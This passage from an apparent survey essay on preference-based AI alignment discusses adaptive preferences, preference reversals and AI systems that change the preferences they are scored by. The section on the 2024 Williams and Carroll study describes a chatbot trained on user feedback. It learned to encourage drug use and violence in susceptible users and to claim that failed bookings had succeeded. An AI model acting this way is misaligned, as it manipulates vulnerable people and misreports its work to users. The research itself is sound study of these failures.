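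The test also has a problem, because participants labelled the examples after the conversation. Interviews showed that the system's suggestions had changed how some of them defined respect, so part of the improvement may come from people adopting the system's ideas and labelling accordingly. *Learning (meta-)preferences* warns of this risk, because an AI's choice of questions can influence which meta-preferences people endorse. A good suggestion may have helped some participants understand their own values better, but a higher score does not distinguish them from participants who were merely led by the system.

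### Judging which values are wiser for someone else

Moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, comes closest to asking for a meta-ranking. A chatbot shows a participant a difficult request, for example from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks how an AI should answer it. The chatbot keeps asking what matters to the participant and turns the answers into a short description of a value, such as helping the girl find people she trusts or work out her own beliefs. The description lists what someone who holds the value would pay attention to when making a choice.

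Participants then read machine-written stories in which a person moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and say whether that person has become wiser. Each "yes" adds an arrow to a graph, from the old value to the new one. An algorithm like the one Google first used to rank web pages then uses the arrows to find the values that rank highest for that kind of situation. A value can rank highest without being the most common if people who hold other values think it wiser.

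The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans, using three requests chosen to be divisive. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience often rose in the graph, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert. On the abortion question, these included values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves.

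These results are encouraging about the process, and agreement on such a question is hard to get. But they show what participants thought of the method, not whether the girl would be better off with the advice it favours. The chatbot also wrote the descriptions and the stories, so how it presented a change could have influenced whether people called that change wiser.

The judgement has the form of a meta-ranking, since a value leads someone to rank options in a certain way and participants rank the values. It avoids part of Watson's objection, because participants are asked what is wiser, not which desire they would like to have. But each participant is judging a change in somebody else. Sen's framework allows this, since a morality can rank anyone's preferences, but Frankfurt's does not, since the unwilling addict's second-order desire matters to his freedom only because it is his own.

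A participant who thinks it wiser for the girl to consult her priest has no craving to resist and will not live with the decision. The participant's answer may draw on hard experience, which makes it better evidence than a quick label, but it is still a preference about what another person should hear. The girl might want to ask her priest, or she might have come to a chatbot because she could not ask him. We could learn which by interviewing her, but the graph gives her the value that other people judged wiser for someone in her position.

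## What if people have stopped wanting what they cannot have?

A person's preferences, and her preferences about those preferences, may both depend on what she has been able to get. In a fable told by Aesop and La Fontaine, a fox finds that he cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his essay *Sour grapes* (1982) and in a book the following year. He called the fox's change of mind adaptive preference formation, in which people devalue what they cannot have and don't notice why.

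Elster asked why policy should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants result from the very limits being evaluated. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes loses nothing, by his own ranking, when he is kept from the grapes. But he ranks them low only because he can't reach them, so his ranking is a poor justification for keeping them from him. The problem arises whether utility is cardinal or ordinal.

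Suppose a health authority can open one clinic. People in Ashby, which lost its clinic last year, would each pay £40 to get it back. People in Barton have never had one, have come to think doctors are unnecessary, and would each pay £5. The two towns are equally large, rich and ill. An analyst who goes by willingness to pay will put the clinic in Ashby. If Ashby had lost its clinic 50 years ago, she might have found little demand in either town. In the extreme case, where people's wants adjust completely to whatever they get, every policy satisfies them afterwards, so preference satisfaction gives no basis for choosing between policies.

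### Sour grapes and other changes of mind

Elster objected to only some preferences that depend on a person's options. A violinist whom every orchestra has turned down is like the fox if she comes to think orchestral playing dull without realising that the rejections are the reason. She might instead accept that she will never get in, and try to grow fonder of teaching. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, roughly a person's control over her own wants. He observed that people who plan tend to value what they can have more highly, while people like the fox devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to.

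If the violinist plays in an orchestra for a season and finds she dislikes it, she has learned something. Elster distinguished learning from sour grapes by whether the change would reverse. If an orchestra offered her a place, a violinist who had stopped wanting one because she couldn't get it would probably want it again, but one who had tried it would still say no. With precommitment, people change their options to suit their preferences, rather than their preferences to suit their options, as when a gambler bars himself from a casino.

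Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster never found a principled line between adaptation (sour grapes) and character planning. Elster called adaptation a "purely causal process", but a decision to grow fond of teaching has causes too. He also said that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, and nobody thinks eating shows a lack of autonomy. He suggested too that meta-preferences shape wants in character planning, whereas drives shape them in adaptation. Against this, Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to want to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no disobedient wants, so she unconsciously suppresses this one. A meta-preference has shaped what she wants, yet she hardly seems more autonomous for it.

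Colburn proposes that a preference is suspect if the person could not hold it while knowing the true explanation for it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach. The violinist's preference for teaching is not suspect on this test, because she can know exactly why she took it up and still want to teach.

In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Tore Sandven rejects Elster's premise that adjusting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy or rationality. If he is right, the people of Barton may be autonomous, but they are still as ill as the people of Ashby, and their willingness to pay still doesn't reflect this.

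### Contentment among the deprived

Sen's version of the objection is that measures of happiness or satisfied desire may not show that people are deprived, even when they are hungry or overworked. As Sen (1987) observed in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, people with little hope of change may sensibly take pleasure in small mercies and want no more than they expect to get, because this spares them disappointment. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, treats Sen's objection as separate from Elster's charge that adaptive preferences are not autonomous.

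Sen was writing about inequality within families. Some scholars had reported that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. They doubted that the idea of personal welfare made sense in such a society. Sen replied that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she thinks of her interests as separate from her family's, and that inequality often lasts because the people it harms accept it. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's.

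Low expectations can also make deprivation worse. In Sen's account of how families divide what they have, a woman who places less value on her own well-being tends to get a smaller share.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave further examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men there could move up to better-paid work but women could not, and she accepted this as the way things were. In Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women without reliable clean water apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme brought them together to discuss them. Then they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. An economist who judged the programme by how satisfied the women were would have concluded that it had failed.

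The best-known figures come from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen compared how the widowers and widows in the survey described their own health.

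| Own description of health | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" or "indifferent" | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" only | 45.6% | 0% |

Sen thought the answers about "indifferent" health were especially informative, because definite illness has clearer outward signs. Widows were generally more deprived than widowers, so he took the gap between their answers as a sign that the widows had come to expect less.

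The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. They come from one place just after a famine, and they don't show how ill either group actually was. Widows may have felt unwell but thought it improper to complain to an interviewer. Someone else in the household may also have answered for them. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) points out this source of bias. A widow who hides her illness has not adapted in Elster's sense, because she still wants to be well.

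Sen (2002), in *Health*, extended the argument to whole populations and warned that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor schools and medical care, had one of the lowest. Americans reported the same illnesses at even higher rates than people in Kerala. Sen concluded that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising when they are ill. But people in Kerala also live longer, and older people are ill more often. In a study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, the odds of reporting an ailment were about four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults.

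Comparisons between individuals show the opposite pattern. In 2009, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues found that Indians with no formal education were about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report having been sick in the previous 15 days. In a 2014 survey, Srinivasan and colleagues also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. So deprived people do not simply stop complaining. They may still underreport their illness, since they are probably much sicker than better-off people, but finding out would require doctors to examine the same people who answered the survey.

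### Which adaptations should count against a preference?

As Breakey notes, few writers want to disregard adaptive preferences altogether. Elster's test depends on how a preference arose, which an outsider can seldom discover. The test also seems to apply to harmless cases. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds drop the wish as they grow up, and are probably better off for it, even if none of them remembers deciding to drop it.

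Nussbaum therefore objects when people stop wanting the things on her list of central capabilities, such as health and bodily safety, which she thinks every society owes its members. By this test, the Andhra Pradesh women's indifference to clean water was a problem whatever its cause. But the test depends on the list being right, and it may let a philosopher overrule a woman who disagrees with the list.

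Serene Khader combines the two approaches in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She would question a preference that is inconsistent with a basic level of flourishing, that was formed in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and that the person would probably change given better conditions and a chance to think it over. Khader denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. Consider a woman who always eats last. She may believe that she deserves less food, or know that asking for more would provoke her husband to beat her. In the second case she wants the food as much as anyone, and needs protection instead of persuasion. Aid workers can't tell the two cases apart by watching her eat, so Khader wants them to ask her.

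Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences in a 2009 article. He argued that a person has good reason to act on a preference she would endorse on reflection, even if it arose because her options were limited. If the violinist drifted into loving her pupils without noticing that the rejections had anything to do with it, but is glad of this on reflection, she has as much reason to teach as someone who always wanted to. This seems right, since most people love a spouse and a home town that they found within a narrow range of options. But Bruckner concedes that it is hard to say how much reflection the test requires. Requiring full information would be asking too much, but people can endorse irrational preferences after a little thought, and Friedman's obedient wife might well endorse her obedience.

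Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, warns that people can dismiss what others say about their own lives by attributing it to adaptation. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of the 153 people with serious disabilities they interviewed called their quality of life good or excellent. Someone who is sure that disability makes life worse can attribute these answers to adaptation. Barnes objects that this assumes the view in dispute, and that nothing a disabled person could say would then count as evidence against that view. The same reasoning would let a hostile majority explain away gay people's contentment.

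Barnes does not deny that people sometimes adapt to deprivation. The widows of Singur differ from Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees because a doctor could have checked whether the widows were ill, and hardly anyone disputes that illness is bad for people. No examination can show that a deaf woman's life goes worse for her than a hearing woman's, so her own account is among the best evidence available. The claim that someone has adapted to deprivation is therefore easier to support when others can check what she lacks without relying on how she feels about it, as in much of medicine.

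### Ratings from people used to less

One problem with using preferences to train AI, according to Li (2026) in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, is that people may have adapted their preferences to constrained circumstances. Suppose parents ask a chatbot what to do for a small child with diarrhoea. It correctly tells them to give plenty of fluids, but doesn't explain how to mix a rehydration drink or which signs mean the child needs urgent help. Parents who can ring a doctor and are used to thorough advice rate the answer 2 out of 5, while parents who live a day's journey from the nearest clinic and have never had any advice rate it 4.

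If equal numbers of parents with and without a clinic rate the answer, its average rating is 3. If 80% of the ratings come from parents without a clinic, the average rises to 3.6. The same answer therefore scores higher when fewer parents have access to good care.

Suppose the developer has time to improve either its medical answers or its cooking answers. The cooking answers average 3.3, and the medical answers have a pooled rating of 3.6, so a developer going by these ratings would start with cooking. It would start with medicine if it asked only the parents who have a doctor. The parents with nobody else to ask have the most to lose from the missing advice, but their own ratings have helped delay the improvement. The woman who expects little from her family is in a similar position.

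A rating of 4 need not be a mistake. These parents may mean, correctly, that the answer is much better than what they usually get, and still want the missing advice. They may not know that there are danger signs to look for. Or they may have stopped hoping for better advice. Only the last of these would be adaptation in Elster's sense, but in all three cases the rating doesn't show what the answer leaves out.

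Health researchers sometimes detect differences in standards by asking everyone to rate the same vignette, a short description of a patient or a consultation, and then allowing for how strictly each person rated it. In a 2019 study, Sanam Roder-DeWan and colleagues showed descriptions of poor care to about 18,000 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries, and more than half rated the care as good or better. This suggests that low standards are common, although the study had no comparison group in rich countries. People used to poor services may also rate AI answers more generously, but this is an inference from health research, not a measured result. To test it, researchers could ask people with and without a regular doctor to rate the same AI answers, then compare both sets of ratings with clinicians' scores.

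Barnes's warning applies if a developer gives less weight to ratings from people it suspects of having low expectations, because the people with the fewest alternatives would then have the least say. These raters also know things that clinicians may not, such as whether they can follow the instructions and buy the ingredients. It would be better to have clinicians check the answer for missing danger signs and to rely on the parents' ratings for the rest.

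Discussion may also reveal wants that a rating form misses. Li describes a 2024 study in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed what rules an AI should follow, and came up with some that differed from developers' rules. This shows that such groups do not simply accept what developers offer, but not that they had low expectations beforehand.

Labels that compare two answers are less vulnerable to low expectations than ratings of a single answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so low expectations that raise both scores equally do not change the label it predicts. A parent who would rate one answer 4 and a fuller one 5 can still pick the fuller one. Comparing them may also raise her standards. Franklin and colleagues note that people judge the same thing differently on its own and beside an alternative. A parent who reads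 about the danger signs in one answer may notice that the other leaves them out.

But expectations can affect one answer more than the other. Suppose one answer suggests a home remedy and the other suggests asking a doctor for a test. A parent without a doctor may choose the home remedy because she can't get the test, or because she long ago stopped thinking of tests as something for people like her. Her label is the same either way. A model trained on many such labels could learn to leave out the test even for parents who could get one.

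A comparison also covers only the answers shown. If both leave out the danger signs, the parents could all prefer the same one and the developer would learn nothing about the omission. This can easily happen when both answers come from the same model, since they are likely to share its gaps. Parents who have never seen a fuller answer cannot ask for one by choosing between two poor ones, and if a chatbot becomes their only source of medical advice, they may come to judge its later answers by its earlier ones.

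## What if the AI system changes the preferences by which it is judged?

If a policy changes people's tastes, should we judge it by the old tastes or the new ones? Economists faced this version of the problem long before chatbots could influence what parents expect of medical advice.

Suppose a council is considering closing a high street to cars for two years. Nina drives to work along it and would have to walk if it closed. She now rates a year of driving at 6 and a year of walking at 2. If the street closes, her tastes will change after a year of walking, and she will rate walking at 9 and driving at 3. If it stays open, her tastes will stay the same.

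| Tastes used to judge both years | Street open | Street closed |
|---|---|---|
| Her present tastes | 12 | 4 |
| Her tastes after a year of walking | 6 | 18 |
| The tastes she actually has each year | 12 | 11 |

Nina opposes the closure before it happens and supports it afterwards. Asking her afterwards will not settle the matter, because she will approve of whatever the council did. The total of the ratings she gives at the time narrowly favours keeping the street open over two years, but favours closing it over three, by 20 to 18. Adding the ratings also assumes that a 9 next year means more to her than a 6 now, much as Pigou assumed that one person's gain could exceed another's.

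According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Harsanyi was the first economist to examine the question in depth, in 1953. He wanted to judge welfare by what people say they prefer, so he had to assume that a person's ratings before and after a change of taste are comparable. Many economists avoided the difficulty by treating tastes as fixed, an approach that George Stigler and Gary Becker defended in 1977. Samuel Bowles objected in 1998 that markets and other institutions shape what people value. If preferences are endogenous, meaning that they depend on the arrangements being assessed, economists who ignore this can neither predict a policy's effects well nor evaluate them coherently.

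The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that someone whose preferences change over time should choose by taking a weighted average of her different selves' utilities. Nina's present tastes favour the open street by 8, and her later tastes favour closing it by 12, so the average favours closure if her present tastes get less than 60% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues think this is progress, but ask how anyone would choose the weights. If Nina reconsidered the weights at every decision, she could start a plan and abandon it halfway.

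### When the system's actions can change the reward

A reward model normally gives an output the same score however the user changes. Carroll and colleagues instead make the person's way of scoring part of the situation that the AI system acts on. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an action a moves the world from state s to state s′ and earns a reward. They add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Two expressions define the extended model:

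T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

The first gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given their current states and the system's action. The second is the reward that someone in cognitive state θ would give a step, so the same step can earn different rewards depending on which θ we use.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. While he is sceptical, he scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 20 and showing him the theories gives 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. Training that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore favour converting Bob, although nobody told the system to persuade him of anything.

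Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for simple cases where a person's tastes can change only once. If her average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, changing her tastes always gives the highest total over a long enough period. Nina's case works the same way. Closing the street lowers her score by 4 in the first year but raises it by 3 in each later year, so the gains exceed the loss by the third year.

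Rewarding the system only for near-term results does not solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click now but later reduces the reader's trust in the site, so a system trained only on immediate clicks will favour such headlines. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait.

The researchers compare eight standards for judging a system. Besides the example of Bob, they use one adapted from Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

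| Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob if it has three steps or more |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob even in a single step, because only the believer's view counts |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one, and converts him again if he begins to doubt |
| Those the person would have given without the system | It cannot aim for better tastes than he would have developed alone, and it still pushes the poet into a life he hates |
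| The person's at each moment, provided that his tastes develop as they would have without the system | Often it can do nothing |
| The person's for the next step only | It serves clickbait, and keeps showing theories to a Bob who already believes them |
| Those of one privileged self, such as a fully informed one | Somebody has to choose that self, and satisfying it can still push the person away from its outlook |
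| Those of every self the person could become, none of whom may rate the result below inaction | Often it can do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to judging by the scores at the end, because annotators judge an output after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Recommender systems trained on clicks are closer to judging by the scores at each moment.

The strictest standard, acceptance by every possible self, extends a test for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew replied that a manipulated person may approve only because of the manipulation, and suggested that she should approve both before and after the nudge. Under his test, the council may not close Nina's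 street, no matter how much she would come to enjoy the walk.

A defender of adding up scores could say that converting Bob is good for him if, as a believer, he enjoys the theories that much. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the sceptical Bob and the believing Bob score on the same scale. The sceptic could also give conversion a far lower score if he knew how long it would last, and the believer could then raise his own scores, with no obvious place to stop.

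They also show that the scores alone do not determine the right choice. Diana is tired and looking at her phone on the sofa. She scores being left there at 10 and being pushed to exercise at −100, but after exercising she scores being pushed at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, so a rule based only on scores must treat the two cases alike, yet many people who would protect Bob would want an AI trainer to push Diana. Colburn's test for adaptive preferences may separate the cases. Diana can know exactly how the trainer changed her mind and still be glad of it, whereas Bob might stop believing the theories if he learned that the system had picked them to raise its score.

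The researchers chose the numbers in these simple examples and assumed that we know how a person would score every step and how those scores would change. The examples therefore show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

A council that changes Nina's tastes probably does so by accident, but a training algorithm searches for whatever raises the score, which may include influencing the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds. After each round, the researchers trained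 the chatbot towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, then used the new version in the next round.

In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful gave higher ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. When users asked it to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, but they did not see the failure. They gave the chatbot lower ratings for admitting the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Users who asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

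Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The rest had more independent characters and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result did not depend on descriptions that called the susceptible users gullible.

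Average scores can hide this kind of harm. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety data to training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to subtler attempts to put users off travelling.

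Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its output, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but not how to exploit one person's weaknesses. Replacing annotators' labels with users' ratings brings the data closer to the economist's ideal of people judging for themselves, but it also makes targeted manipulation easier, because users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk to the model.

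The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers concede that the setup in which people enjoy a harmful act and then give higher ratings is unrealistic. Much of the behaviour the chatbot learned exploited users' existing wishes or ignorance without changing their tastes. For example, a traveller who believes a false booking confirmation still wants the same flight.

Studies of real people have tested parts of this process. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, RLHF led models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. In the 2025 experiments by Cheng and by Rathje and their colleagues, agreeable chatbots shifted the views of the people who rated them highly. In a 2025 trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it, but they chose how much to use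 it, so growing loneliness may have led to the heavier use. None of the 2025 studies trained a chatbot on its participants' ratings. OpenAI did use its users' ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew, but its published account reports no test of whether the model had singled out susceptible users.

### Limits on how far a system may change people

One remedy is to penalise a system for moving people away from a baseline. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain that the person's starting point is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news service corrects a reader's beliefs. The paper describes an alternative that estimates how the person would have changed without the system and penalises only departures from that path.

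Researchers can sometimes observe how people live without a system. Before the 2018 American elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. They also valued Facebook at less money afterwards, so what people would pay for it depended partly on the habit of using it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, draws a general lesson for AI: a system can be very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare.

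But life without the system may be bad. If a gambler's habit is getting worse, penalizing a chatbot for changing that course would discourage it from helping him stop.

Another remedy is to ask people which changes they would accept. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what one wants from preferences about how one comes to want it. A man may wish he liked exercise but object to an app that uses subliminal messages to make him like it. A developer who asked him would learn to encourage the change but avoid the method. However, he would answer from his present preferences, and may refuse changes he would later be glad of. He also has to foresee the methods a system might use, and the system may influence his answer the next time the developer asks.

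Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to limit the whole path that a person's preferences take. Their system would still try to raise the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- It does not set her short-term wants and longer-term values against each other too much.
- She does not regret the path when she looks back from the end of it.
- Her preferences do not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
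- Her factual beliefs become no less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

To limit movement, the developer measures the distance at each step between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline. No single distance may exceed a set maximum, and their sum may not exceed a total, B. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would stay at 5 out of 10 over three terms without a tutor, but would go from 5 to 6 to 7 with a good human tutor. If the baseline is no tutor, an AI tutor with the same effect as the human one would have a total distance of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and the rule would forbid it if B were 2. If the baseline is the human tutor, the total would be 0. Kanwal and Tran suggest the human tutor as a possible baseline in education, but whoever chooses it has already decided that this much interest in mathematics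 is acceptable.

The conditions also depend on one another. Bob the believer would approve of his conversion in hindsight, so the condition about regret would not protect him. The condition about accurate beliefs might, if the theories make checkable claims. But it would not protect someone whom a chatbot had gradually won over to a new moral or political outlook, because Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they have not tested the proposal on a working system.

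### Teachers change preferences too

Most people do not think the human tutor has manipulated the pupil, although she has changed what the pupil wants. Doctors and friends who give good advice also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems cannot plausibly be prevented from influencing preferences, since any system that people use regularly directs their attention and makes some activities easier than others. They also criticise the rule that every possible self must accept the result. They expect it to recommend doing nothing too often, because doing nothing always passes.

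There seems to be no neutral baseline for judging an AI tutor's influence on a pupil's preferences. If the tutor does nothing, her friends, her phone and whatever else fills her time will still shape them. That doesn't make all influences equally good. People already distinguish a tutor who explains why a proof works from one who flatters a pupil into staying, partly because they don't rely on the pupil's approval alone. If a developer trained an AI tutor only on pupils' ratings, children who had come to love mathematics and children who had come to love easy lessons could give it the same high scores. The developer would have to test the children to tell the two groups apart.

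## Do people have definite preferences for a label to record?

It is hard to show whether an annotator had any preference before being asked to state one. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when asked, and that they can give opposite answers to what looks like the same question when it is asked in two different ways.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

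Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot. They chose one bet from each pair and said how strongly they preferred it. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students contradicted that choice by asking more for the long shot. They had reported preferences just as strong in these cases as in the others, so they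 do not seem to have been indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and then lower it too little to allow for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. One participant said he had valued a bet differently on its own "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Carelessness alone does not explain the students' reversals. Suppose that each student has a true preference but sometimes makes a mistake in choosing or pricing, and let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. To fit the first experiment's results, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, and mistakes should then produce equal numbers of reversals in each direction. Instead, students chose the safe bet but priced the long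 shot higher in 42.5% of responses, and chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in only 3.1%.

Money and careful instruction did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash, and 11 of them reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers. He showed those who still refused how he could sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back at their own lower price, and start again. Nine changed at least one answer, three of them only after this demonstration. The other two insisted that their answers showed how they really felt.

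Economists were suspicious of the result, and Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, repeated the experiment with controls for 13 possible explanations, including that the earlier experimenters had been psychologists. Students who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time when nothing was at stake and 70% when they played for money.

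Practice makes more difference. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) found that reversals became less common when people priced bets repeatedly in markets and learned the results. Annotators seldom get this kind of practice, because they usually see a pair of answers once and never find out how well an answer served the person who asked.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, attribute most reversals to a failure of procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking will reveal the same ranking, rather than to people ranking bets in a circle. The failure occurs mainly because people overprice long shots. Collins and James (2015) think that both the method of asking and the randomness of people's choices are needed to explain the data.

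Ratings can also disagree with prices. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that, under certain conditions, people seemed to add a bet's odds to its prize when they rated how attractive it was, but to multiply the two when they priced it. Suppose someone gives the safe bet 9 for its odds and 2 for its prize, and gives the long shot 4 and 5. The safe bet leads 11 to 9 if they add these scores, but the long shot leads 20 to 18 if they multiply them. Their ranking of the bets could therefore change even if their scores for the odds and prizes didn't.

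AI developers face this problem too, because they collect both ratings of single answers and comparisons of two. As Lambert notes, the public dataset UltraFeedback pairs a highly rated answer with a poorly rated one, which assumes that a direct comparison would give the same order. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover tested this assumption in 2023 and found that rankings inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, counting cases where only one method gave a tie. Annotators sometimes rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. Models trained on comparisons did better when people judged by comparing answers, but not when they judged by rating them.

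### Prices from a social security number

The amount a person is willing to pay for products can depend on an arbitrary number, even when the person ranks the products consistently. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers ended in 80 to 99 offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 from those whose numbers ended in 00 to 19. Yet nearly all the students, whatever their number, offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

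The researchers concluded that demand curves may not reflect consumers' true preferences in any sense that matters for welfare. An economist who saw only these students' offers could draw a smooth curve and mistake it for evidence of settled preferences.

People may not even know whether they want something. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, describes students who heard that their professor would give a poetry reading. The researchers asked some whether they would pay $2 to attend, and others whether they would attend if someone paid them $2. When the students learned that the reading was free, 35% of those who had been asked about paying wanted to go, compared with 8% of those who had been asked about being paid.

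A random number probably moves people's valuations less than the keyboard figures suggest, and not in every setting. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random numbers had little or no effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods. A 2021 meta-analysis of such studies by Lunzheng Li and colleagues found a moderate effect on average, smaller than in the original work.

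For AI training, the coherence of the students' answers matters more than the size of the effect. Developers check annotators by looking at whether their labels are consistent with one another, and the students would have passed. An annotator who sees an excellent answer first may rate later answers harshly but still rank them sensibly. Having her compare pairs of answers removes the arbitrary level of her ratings, but her idea of what counts as good may still be arbitrary, for example if she picked it up from the first examples in her guidelines.

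### The last apple in the bowl

Sen pointed out in 1993 that a choice can reasonably depend on what other options are available. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, because she does not want to deprive anyone else. She would have taken one if there had been two. An economist who compares these choices would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing.

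One reply is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple differs from taking an apple and leaving another, so the guest is consistent. But we know to draw this distinction only because we know about her manners. With a detailed enough description of each option, any behaviour becomes consistent, and an observer cannot tell from the choices which details she cares about.

People can also learn something from the menu of options. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but not if the acquaintance also offered him cocaine. His taste for tea is the same, but he has learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

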